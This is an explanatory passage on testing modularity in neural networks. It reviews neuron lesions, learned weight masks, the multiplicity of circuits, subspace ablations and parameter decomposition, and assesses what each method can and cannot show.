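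At least one group of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the test passages. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when a group had to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3 per cent for twelve layers. With groups of at most 16 neurons, the share was 6.7 per cent.

Some passages pass by luck, because the method tries thousands of groups and many combinations of layers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the groups' sizes and the layers they spanned. The shuffled groups passed on 2.9 per cent of passages, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones. The real groups clearly do better than chance, but luck could account for a sizeable part of the 10.3 per cent.

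Even when a group passes the test, it accounts only for what the MLP neurons in certain layers add to the prediction, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working normally.

The model may still use small, separable groups on the other 90 per cent of passages. The method might have missed groups because the data contained too few relevant examples, the scores overlooked important neurons, or the algorithm divided the graph badly. It covers only the position of the prediction, so it can't find a group that reads a number in one place and uses it in another. At each setting, the algorithm assigns every neuron to a single group, which would split up any groups that share neurons. A passage can also fail because no set of layers affects the prediction enough to meet the layer condition.

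These passages also do not show that more groups remain to be found. Shilov and colleagues say that their figure is not an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain, but the experiment does not establish how much higher the true figure is. The groups found so far mostly do simple things. When a language model sorted them by function, 31 per cent of the passages explained by a sorted group involved common phrases, and only 3 per cent involved retrieving information or computing an answer.

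### Compensation by other neurons

The "an" group also shows why a lesion that does no damage is weak evidence. The researchers silenced all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the group's six members and the always-on neurons, then tried every combination of the six on 100 passages where the group had passed the tests. One neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the group's effect alone. With only that neuron left, the average shift was 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were silent. But removing it from the full group barely changed the prediction, because the other five could make up for it, and removing any other single member also had almost no effect. Removing the layer-14 neuron together with one in layer 5 raised the shift to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20.

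Someone who silenced these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The same could happen with groups, because if two groups can do the same job, the effect of losing it appears only when both are silenced. Testing every pair of groups is practical for a few dozen groups but not for thousands. Redundancy also varies a good deal. In the group that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the average shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

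### Damage doesn't reveal the computation

A lesion experiment can detect damage only to the abilities it measures. If a group of neurons handles Portuguese grammar but researchers test only arithmetic, the group will appear to do nothing. The image classifier experiments measured overall accuracy and accuracy on each class, so they couldn't detect a sub-task that affected neither.

When a lesion destroys an ability, the group might perform the whole task, perform one step of it, or supply something the rest of the network needs. If a task takes three steps in sequence, silencing the neurons responsible for any one of them ruins the answer. The sufficiency tests rule out some of these possibilities, because the group must preserve the prediction while its neighbours are silenced. But the test for the "an" group leaves every other layer intact, so those layers could still compute much of the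 prediction.

Knowing which neurons perform a task does not explain how they do it. He et al. give the example of a cash register. Someone can know that it adds, and which parts do the adding, without knowing whether it represents numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. Shilov et al. found a group of eight neurons that a model uses for addition. Given a passage about 43 cases, 40 of them at the border, the model correctly predicted that three remained, but it predicted four when those eight neurons were disabled. Disabling the neurons shows that they matter for this calculation, but not whether they calculate the answer, recall it, or combine several rough estimates.

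## Finding the weights each task needs with learned masks

Disabling a neuron cuts every signal that passes through it, so two computations can look inseparable just because they share a neuron. Suppose a neuron receives inputs x₁ and x₂ through weights w₁ and w₂ and passes its activation to the output through a weight v, so that y = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and all three weights are 1. In task A, x₂ is always 0 and the network must output x₁. In task B, x₁ is always 0 and the network must output x₂. Disabling the neuron makes the network fail both tasks, but setting w₁ to zero makes it fail only task A.

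In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) treat neurons as wires and weights as the parts that do the computing, so they look for modules among the weights. Given a trained network and one task, their method searches for a small set of weights that can still do the task when all the others are set to zero.

### How the search works

A weight mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Multiplying the weights by the mask keeps some and removes the rest. Csordás and colleagues learn the mask as follows:

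1. Train the network on the full problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target task, usually a subset of the original training examples.
3. Give each weight an adjustable number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight: σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). At the start, every weight has a keep-probability of 0.9.
4. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, apply it to the weights, and measure the error on the target task.
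5. Adjust the numbers l to reduce the error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l values. The penalty pushes every keep-probability down, so a weight survives only if the task needs it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, then keep the weights with a probability above 0.5 and remove the others.

The hard part is step 5. Training works by asking how the error would change if a number changed slightly, but a weight is either in the mask or out of it, and a random draw has no slope. The method gets around this with the Gumbel-sigmoid, which draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

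- s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

The mask value is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It is 1 exactly when log U₁ / log U₂ is less than eˡ, which has probability σ(l) for any temperature τ. All the randomness is in U₁ and U₂, so when they are held fixed, s changes smoothly with l. Rounding s to 0 or 1 would make the gradient zero, so the researchers use a straight-through gradient. They compute the error with the rounded value but adjust l as if they had used s.

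Rounding the mask values to zero or one means the mask can only keep or remove each weight. Arbitrary values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

If the penalty α is too small, the masks keep weights that the tasks don't need, and two tasks appear to share more than they do. If it is too large, the masks remove weights that the tasks need. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full problem and raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network recovers, for example, 95 per cent of the original performance.

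### Comparing two masks

Once each task has a mask, two numbers measure how much the masks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same overlap by the size of the smaller mask. In the three-weight network, task A needs w₁ and v, and task B needs w₂ and v. The masks share one of the three weights, so the IoU is 1/3. Each mask has two weights, so the IoMin is 1/2. If one task's weights all lie inside a much larger mask for another task, the IoMin is 1 but the IoU can be small.

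Nobody knows how much overlap to expect from a modular network, so the researchers rely more on task performance than on overlap. They keep only task A's weights and test both tasks. Then they invert the mask, removing task A's weights and keeping all the others, and test both tasks again. If A needs weights that B doesn't, the inverted mask should severely reduce performance on A but not on B, which is one half of a double dissociation.

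This test works only if the tasks share no weights. In the three-weight network, inverting task A's mask removes the shared weight v along with w₁, so task B also fails, even though w₂ is intact.

Csordás and colleagues use these tests to look for specialization and reuse. A network shows specialization if it uses different weights for different functions, and reuse if it uses the same weights each time it needs a given function. A pocket calculator shows both, since it has separate circuits for adding and multiplying and uses the same adding circuit for every addition.

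### Addition and multiplication

To test for specialization, the researchers trained an MLP and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores in memory, to add or multiply two numbers between 0 and 99 and output the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specifies which operation to perform. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, which favors sharing weights between them.

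The masks for the two operations overlapped most near the inputs and outputs and least in the middle. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could be at most about 0.26, even if multiplication used all of addition's weights. Each masked network scored 100 per cent on its mask's operation and at most 3 per cent on the other. The MLP with the addition mask added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication, whereas the masked LSTM mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

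The inverted masks gave weaker evidence of modularity. Without the addition weights, the MLP scored 13 per cent on addition and 69 per cent on multiplication. Without the multiplication weights, it scored about 20 per cent on both. The LSTM failed at both operations under either inverted mask. Neither network showed a double dissociation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks have some bias towards specialization but that the separation here is limited.

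### Adding twice

To test for reuse, the researchers reversed the design. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d separately. Both tasks are addition, so a single adder could do both. Because a single adder can't handle two sums at once, the MLP received one pair at a time, with the other pair set to zero. The LSTM could take the pairs in any order.

These are the results for the mask trained on the first pair, where guessing would score 1 per cent:

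| Network | Weights in use | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Only the first pair's weights | 100% | 1% |
| MLP | All except the first pair's weights | 20% | 94% |
| MLP | The same, but removing them from hidden layers only | 7% | 62% |
| LSTM | Only the first pair's weights | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All except the first pair's weights | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | The same, but removing them from hidden layers only | 16% | 97% |

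The scores of 1 per cent are weak evidence on whether the two pairs share an adder, because the pairs have separate inputs and outputs. A mask trained on the first pair drops the connections that carry the second. That explanation doesn't apply to the hidden-layer rows, where the input and output layers used a mask trained on the whole problem and so kept the connections for both pairs. If one adder in the hidden layers served both pairs, removing it would ruin both sums. Instead, the LSTM lost the first sum and kept the second almost perfectly, while the MLP kept most of the second.

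To test whether the method could find shared weights, the researchers copied the trained input and output weights of one pair into the positions for the other, so that the hidden layers received the same signals from both. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. So one adder can serve both pairs, and the method can detect a shared adder, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

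### From digits to commands

Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse in a more practical setting, permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks in which each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way. A network that has learned one task needs only a new first layer to unscramble the next. After each task, they froze the weights its mask had kept and reset the others, and they always allowed a fresh first layer. The later layers could have shared nearly all their weights between tasks, but they shared less than 20 per cent until they ran out of free weights. They shared far more when the researchers favoured reuse by setting the initial probability of keeping a weight to about 0.88 for old weights and about 0.27 for unused ones.

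The next experiment used SCAN, a set of written commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. Networks trained on some combinations of words typically fail on others. Either they have learned the right rules but can't connect a new word to them, or they have memorized patterns instead of rules. To find out which was true, the researchers trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands. They then trained masks on restricted sets, such as one in which "jump" appears only alone, and tested the masked networks on the missing combinations.

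Performance fell sharply. The search had removed weights that the restricted set didn't need, so the networks had been using those weights only for particular combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, the search removed nearly half of the weights leading to the "jump" action. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence of pattern-matching. The result also fits a network that has a general rule for "twice" but needs separate weights for each word to reach it. The weights linking "jump" to that rule would go unused when "jump" never appears with "twice".

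The same pattern appeared on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems. Transformers learned easy, medium and hard versions of five kinds of problem, including sorting and differentiation. For all five, networks with masks trained on the easy version did worse on the hard version than unmasked networks, although the same rules govern both versions. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

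In image classifiers, the researchers trained each mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it could drop any weights that only the tenth class needed. They left the output layer's connections to that class in place. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in ResNet-110, a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Without its airplane weights, the small network labelled airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

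Training favored masks that removed any weights that made the network answer "airplane", since that answer was always wrong on the nine remaining classes. The masks may therefore show the easiest way to suppress a class rather than all the weights the network uses to recognize it. The small network also depended more on class-specific weights when trained with dropout, which is consistent with the clusters that Filan and colleagues found.

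### Why the network learns the same thing twice

A network that specializes without reusing anything has to learn the same function separately in each place it is needed. In double addition, each adder learns from only one of the two pairs of numbers, so neither benefits from the other's training examples. Duplication also makes an ability harder to remove, because finding and disabling one adder would leave the other working.

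Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is moving data. To share an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send the answers to different places. In an ordinary network, the weights that move a number also transform it, so training has to find an unusual arrangement that moves numbers unchanged. A transformer's attention heads solve only part of the problem. A transformer can use one multiplier for a × b and c × d in the same layer, but for a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, with other weights.

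This explanation implies that tasks with common inputs and outputs should share more weights. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) found extensive sharing in a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus, with an extra input naming the target. Of the weights that at least one mask kept, 98 per cent appeared in every mask and about 1.5 per cent belonged to a single target. About 85 per cent of those target-specific weights came directly from the input that names the target.

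But the masks removed only a third of the network, so each one must have kept at least 65 per cent of the weights. Masks that large overlap heavily whatever the network does, and a stronger penalty might have revealed more separation. The tasks are also nearly identical, unlike adding and multiplying.

### Did the search find a part or build one?

A network with a million weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, and choosing among them is itself a form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a Wide ResNet-50 with random, untrained weights contains a subnetwork that classifies ImageNet photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34. A masked network that adds numbers perfectly may therefore show only that removing weights can produce an adder, and the full network might add in some other way.

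Csordás and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller in their case. They search trained networks for abilities those networks already have, so the easiest solution should be to keep the weights that already do the job. They also ran two tests:

- **Repeating the search:** they trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, for ten pairs in each of ten networks. The two masks had an average IoU of 93 per cent.
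- **Masking half the network:** they masked only the early layers or only the later ones. If a masked layer had started doing something new, its unmasked neighbours would receive signals they couldn't use. Accuracy fell little in almost every case. The exception was a very large MLP on double addition with its early layers masked, and a smaller version of the same network behaved normally.

The first test shows that the search is consistent, but the search could also be consistent if it built the same artificial subnetwork each time. The test was run on image classifiers, whereas the clearest evidence against reuse comes from the addition networks. The second test addresses the objection more directly.

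A further experiment weakens their case. When the researchers removed the first pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers unmasked, the networks still scored about 90 per cent on both pairs, so the hidden weights that the mask had singled out for the first pair were not necessary. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each do the sum, but say the cause remains unclear.

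Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), used masks to keep only the 5 per cent of weights that worked best for each sub-task, and checked that these masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, showed which of the mask tests remains valid under this comparison. They trained image models to pick the odd one out of four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then learned separate masks for "inside" and "touching", and did the same for other pairs of rules and for grammatical rules in BERT-Small, a small language model. If the network handles the two rules separately, the "inside" weights alone should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the network without those weights should do better on "touching"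 than on "inside".

In untrained networks, masks often found subnetworks that followed one rule and not the other, although the networks had learned neither. These subnetworks failed the removal test, however. Removing the subnetwork from an untrained ResNet-50 left accuracy at chance on both rules, and removing it from an untrained BERT-Small often lowered accuracy on the rule it did not follow.

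Lepori and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on six rules in ResNet-50. At the 5 per cent level, the kept-weight scores didn't differ significantly for any rule, while the removal scores differed for three. In BERT-Small, the removal scores differed for all four rules. Testing a mask without also testing its inverse is therefore poor evidence that the trained network is modular. The same caution applies to the measurements in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) of how well the weights kept for one rule perform on others.

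### Many masks for one task

Later methods build the removal test into the search. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies one such method, DiscoGP, to speech models. DiscoGP rewards a mask for matching the original model's outputs, for being small, and for leaving the rest of the model close to random guessing on the task. The third reward rules out subnetworks that the model could do without. But it doesn't depend on whether the rest of the model keeps its other abilities, so a mask could earn it by selecting parts that every task needs.

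More than one subnetwork can perform the same task, so the one a learned mask finds may not be unique. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several subnetworks that each reproduced the whole network's behaviour with no errors. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP to mask connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, rather than individual weights, and added a penalty for reusing connections that an earlier search had chosen.

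The main task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Two searches returned sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. The model completed every sentence correctly using either set alone, and removing either set cut its accuracy to about 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two names. The sets shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1 per cent, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared every time.

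Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has no single mechanism for a task like this. Their results complicate that conclusion, because the model got over 90 per cent of the sentences right with only the 11 common connections, and 87 per cent with only three of them. Those three form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely reduced accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. Removing all three from the subnetworks found earlier lowered those subnetworks' average accuracy to 52 per cent. A new search that excluded the three found no subnetwork with accuracy above 80 per cent.

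The researchers then split the task by the order in which the names appear and searched again without the three connections. This time they found accurate subnetworks for each order. The three shared connections therefore seem to matter for the task as a whole, but not for either half alone. Which part of a network counts as responsible for an ability depends on how researchers define the ability.

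Finding different masks for two tasks doesn't necessarily show that a network fails to reuse its weights. If one task has many possible masks, the search may find a different mask for each task even when either mask would serve both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this phantom specialization and reports it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where changing the inputs produced subnetworks that looked different but were functionally interchangeable. Low overlap between two tasks' masks is stronger evidence against reuse when masks from repeated searches on one task overlap much more, and when each mask fails on the other task for reasons other than missing inputs.

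When researchers have several subnetworks to choose from, they usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness, meaning that its behaviour is closest to the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared subnetworks of the same size from the same search method and found that the more faithful one sometimes performed worse on new examples.

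## Modules that are subspaces of activations

Disabling neurons and masking weights can both miss a division that doesn't line up with individual neurons or weights. In the mixed two-neuron network, where h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, each neuron takes part in both computations. But turning the axes of the plane by 45 degrees replaces the two neurons with two new coordinates:

- z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = x₁
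- z₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = x₂

Suppose x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, so the neurons' activations are about 2.83 and 1.41. To remove x₁, a researcher sets z₁ to zero and rotates back to the neuron axes, which leaves activations of about 0.71 and −0.71. Both activations have changed, but the network now outputs 0 and 1, so it has lost x₁ and kept x₂ exactly.

In two dimensions, plotting the points is enough to find the right rotation. A layer of 256 neurons has too many possible rotations to search by eye, so researchers use training to look for a useful one, much as they do for weight masks.

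### Task variance in recurrent networks

The subspace experiments respond to an earlier test of single neurons. That test comes from a 2019 study in which neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 cognitive tasks at once. For every neuron and task, they computed the task variance, which is how much the neuron's activation varies across the task's stimuli when the noise is switched off.

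They then grouped neurons that had similar variances across all the tasks. In networks with softplus or ReLU activations, this produced clusters that each served a few related tasks, and lesioning the clusters supported the grouping. In one network, one group was active when the network had to attend to one type of stimulus, and a second group when it had to attend to the other. Disabling either group made the network fail the corresponding task but did not affect the other tasks. Disabling a third group, active in both cases, impaired every decision-making task.

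Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that sets negative values to zero, had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering algorithm allowed.

To compare two tasks, A and B, they computed each neuron's fractional task variance:

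- FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A and V_B are the neuron's variances on the two tasks. A neuron with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. Saha and colleagues count a neuron as specialized if its score is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance on one task is more than three times its variance on the other.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argue that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these don't line up with neurons. They trained networks on 15 tasks, split each task into stages such as seeing a stimulus or remembering it, and measured which stages had similar patterns of variance. The stages grouped in much the same way in tanh networks as in networks with visible clusters of neurons.

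They also explain why softplus networks would line up with neurons. Computations that might interfere need to use perpendicular directions. Two activity patterns are perpendicular when the neuron-by-neuron products of their activations add up to zero. If activations can't be negative, neither can these products, so the sum is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. With tanh, activations can be negative, so the patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are perpendicular even though both use both neurons. A penalty on activity, which Driscoll and colleagues also used, adds to the pressure to keep neurons silent.

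This can't be the whole explanation, because rectified tanh is never negative but produced few clusters in the 2019 experiment. However, *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) found that networks with sigmoid activations, which level off like tanh but are never negative, behaved more like ReLU networks than tanh networks on two simple tasks. That comparison is of the paths that activity takes over time, not of clusters of neurons.

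Driscoll and colleagues also found that their networks reused computations. Several tasks that required remembering a direction relied on the same ring attractor, a ring of stable activity patterns with one pattern for each direction. Even networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, shared such structures between tasks. Csordás and colleagues found no such reuse in their addition networks, but those networks had separate inputs and outputs for each pair of numbers, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' tasks shared stimulus inputs and response outputs.

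### Three kinds of map

Saha and colleagues devised a causal test based on the idea of hidden clusters. They multiply a layer's activations h by a square matrix Q and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B, and a residual block for everything else. To disable function A, they set its block to zero, undo the multiplication by applying the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. In recurrent networks, they do this at every time step.

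They limit Q in three ways, each less strict than the one before:

- **Permutation:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** Q can rotate the activations, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Linear (invertible):** Q can also stretch and skew the activations, as long as the operation can be undone.

Some computations are separable only at the third level. Suppose h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the network outputs y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₂. Changing x₁ moves the activations horizontally, while changing x₂ moves them along the diagonal, 45 degrees away. No rotation separates the two computations cleanly in both directions. With the original axes, for example, setting h₁ to zero leaves y₂ correct, but setting h₂ to zero turns y₁ into x₁ + x₂. With the skewed coordinates z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂, setting either coordinate to zero removes one input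 and leaves the output that depends on the other input correct.

Skewing can turn small errors in the activations into large ones, and this risk grows as the directions come closer together. The condition number of Q, which is its largest stretch divided by its smallest, measures the risk. It is 1 for any rotation and about 2.6 for the skewed coordinates above, but it would be at least about 115 if the two directions were only one degree apart. Saha and colleagues therefore penalize large condition numbers.

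For the recurrent networks, they train Q together with two simple readouts. One must produce task A's correct answers from block A alone, and the other must produce task B's from block B alone. This training rewards blocks that contain enough information for a task, but it doesn't directly reward blocks whose removal would damage only that task, so the ablation tests something the training didn't optimize.

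A double-dissociation index summarizes the ablations. Disabling each block causes an intended loss of accuracy on its own task and a collateral loss on the other. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two collateral losses, or zero if the difference is negative.

One set of networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Disabling the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent and on colour from 87 to 84 per cent. Disabling the colour block lowered accuracy on colour from 87 to 56 per cent and on motion from 87 to 85 per cent. The smaller of the two intended losses is about 0.31 and the larger of the two collateral losses about 0.04, so the index is close to 0.28. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the index could not exceed about 0.37 unless a network did worse than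 guessing, and 0.28 is most of what was possible.

### What the recurrent networks showed

In the tanh networks that performed two unrelated tasks, the index was at most 0.08 when the modules were sets of neurons. A rotation raised it to 0.37 and a linear map to 0.47. In softplus networks, a rotation raised it from 0.59 to 0.73.

The linear map scored slightly lower there, at 0.70. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. The lower score must come from an imperfect search or variation between trials.

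The networks that judged motion or colour also used tanh. In these networks, neurons and rotations gave an index of about zero or less at every block size, and only the linear map gave a higher one. This suggests that the two computations occupy directions that aren't perpendicular, as in the skewed example.

Two choices probably make these scores somewhat optimistic. First, Saha and colleagues regularly measured during training how much disabling each block harmed its own task, and kept the version of Q for which this harm was greatest. This favoured maps that did well on part of the final index, although they measured that index on new trials. Second, 0.47 is the highest score across all the block sizes and limits on the condition number that they tried for the tanh networks.

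Two other pairs of tasks had low indices despite the same advantages. The tasks in each pair required the same comparison. In the first pair, one task also had a delay, and in the second, one also had a cue about which stimuli to use. The highest index in tanh networks was 0.000 for the delay pair and 0.002 for the cue pair. Even in softplus networks it was only about 0.05. These low values are expected, because a double dissociation shouldn't appear when one task contains the other.

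### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to models that others had trained. These models don't have two tasks with separate answers, so the researchers trained Q on pairs of similar inputs instead. For images, they wanted to separate content (the scene) from style (features such as texture and colour). They redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. They then trained Q to place images of the same scene close together in the content block and images in the same style close together in the style block.

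The test used 100 new scenes in 100 new styles, so 99 other images shared each image's scene and 99 shared its style. For every image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the image's style in the style block, divided by the same share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the image's scene in the content block, divided by the same share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

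For language models, the researchers tried to separate grammar from meaning. For each of 627 test sentences, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same grammar but different words. The researchers hid one paraphrase among the 70 grammatical matches, or one grammatical match among the 70 paraphrases, and checked which block placed the hidden sentence nearest to the original. Their score is the right block's accuracy minus the other block's, divided by the right block's accuracy, so 0 means no separation.

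The main text of the paper attributes one table of language results to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The caption instead names Pythia 410M, and the appendix lists the same numbers under that model, with different numbers for GPT-2 XL. These figures follow the appendix:

| Model and measure | No separation | Permutation | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (images), style ratio | 1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
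| Swin-Base (images), content ratio | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Pythia 410M, grammar score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M, meaning score | 0 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, grammar score | 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning score | 0 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

In Swin-Base and GPT-2 XL, sets of neurons separated almost nothing, rotations separated a good deal, and linear maps generally separated more. The same pattern held for several other types of image model, but in ResNets even a linear map separated very little.

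The language scores need more caution, because a high score doesn't mean that the block usually finds the right sentence. Accuracies of 20 per cent for the right block and 1 per cent for the other would also give a score of 0.95. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share words with the original, which makes separating meaning less surprising. They report that sentences with the same grammar rarely have the same word in the same position. But in the one set they print, all ten sentences contain "through" and "when", so a block that responded to small words might do well on that set without representing grammar in any deeper sense.

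A harder test of the image results used pictures that combine the outline of one animal with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The content block found pictures with the same shape, and the style block found pictures with the same texture. But both blocks did well on texture, so the test is better evidence for the content block than for the style block.

### What the controls rule out

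Saha and colleagues chose the functions in advance and trained the map to separate them. A flexible enough map might separate almost anything, so they ran several controls:

- **Random maps:** in ten motion-and-colour networks, they replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.001.
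- **Shuffled answers:** they retrained the maps for the same networks after shuffling the motion and colour answers. The average index was 0.01.
- **Shuffled labels:** they trained maps for Swin-Base with randomly reassigned content and style labels. The ratios on test images stayed close to 1.
- **Overlapping functions:** they tried to separate the exact content of an image of a digit from the digit's category. Since the content determines the category, this should be impossible, and the method found no double dissociation.

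These controls show that the method doesn't create a separation from nothing. But they are a weak test, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new data, so any method tested on new data should fail on them. They don't show whether the trained network itself keeps the two functions apart or whether both kinds of information are merely present in its activations. An untrained network would help to answer that, as it did for weight masks, but the controls don't include one. A random network passes on much of the information in its input, and a trained map might be able to sort that information into blocks.

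The retrieval tests show that the content block holds information about content, but they leave open whether the model needs the block to recognize objects, because nobody disabled it. Saha and colleagues propose that experiment as a next step, and results from their own motion-and-colour networks show why it matters. In each network, they found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for the colour. Each accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in its quantity, and the two were almost perpendicular. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

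Retrieval also gives linear maps an advantage that doesn't depend on what the model uses. A map can stretch a direction in which activations barely vary until it dominates the distances between inputs. When Saha and colleagues varied the sizes of the blocks in image models, some maps had condition numbers around 10,000, although the vast majority were well below the level that makes a matrix numerically unstable. They found separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so separation didn't require extreme stretching. But stretching may partly explain the large gap between rotations and linear maps.

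Disabling the residual block in the motion-and-colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent, so both tasks depended on information outside their own blocks. In this respect the residual block resembles the group of neurons that served every decision-making task in the 2019 experiment. Saha and colleagues describe this information as shared or redundant, and leave open how it is organized.

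They also don't show whether the approach extends beyond two functions. The map that separates function A from function B may differ from the one that separates A from C, so success on each pair wouldn't guarantee that a single map could give every function its own block.

### Splitting the weights into components

A subspace of activations shows where a network might hold the information for a computation. The weights do the computing, and they can mix two computations in the same way that neurons do. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations of the mixed network by a two-by-two weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It multiplies the part of the signal that carries x₁ by 3 and leaves the part that carries x₂ unchanged. Setting any one of the four weights to zero would alter both, so no weight mask can separate them. But the matrix is the sum of two others:

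- rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which handle x₁ and ignore x₂
- rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which handle x₂ and ignore x₁

Parameter decomposition searches for such components, which must add up to the original weights. Unlike the subspace method, it doesn't require specifying two functions first. It assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it, the method picks the few components that matter most for an input and runs the network again using only their sum. Training pushes this smaller network to match the original's output, pushes all the components to add up to the original weights, and favours simple components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* assumes, roughly, that a network's mechanisms add up in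 its weights. It reports that this was approximately true of the networks it studied and calls it an empirical question for larger ones.

Giving each component a full copy of the weights would take too much memory for a large network, so the stochastic method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, as both matrices in the example do. There can be more subcomponents than neurons, which lets the method handle features in superposition.

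Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete language model. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact.
2. Train a second network to predict, at each position in a text, how important each subcomponent is, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential).
3. Shrink the subcomponents by any amount that their importance allows. A subcomponent with importance 0 can shrink to nothing, while one with importance 1 has to stay intact.
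4. Measure how far the model's predictions shift, and adjust the subcomponents and the importance scores to reduce the shift.
5. At the same time, penalize high importance scores, subcomponents that are important on many inputs, and a large remainder.

Step 3 treats subcomponents as unimportant only if the prediction holds when any combination of them is removed. Removing them all together isn't a sufficient test, because two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one alone ruins the prediction. Checking every combination is impossible, so the stochastic method tries random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an adversarial search, which adjusts the removals step by step to damage the prediction as much as possible.

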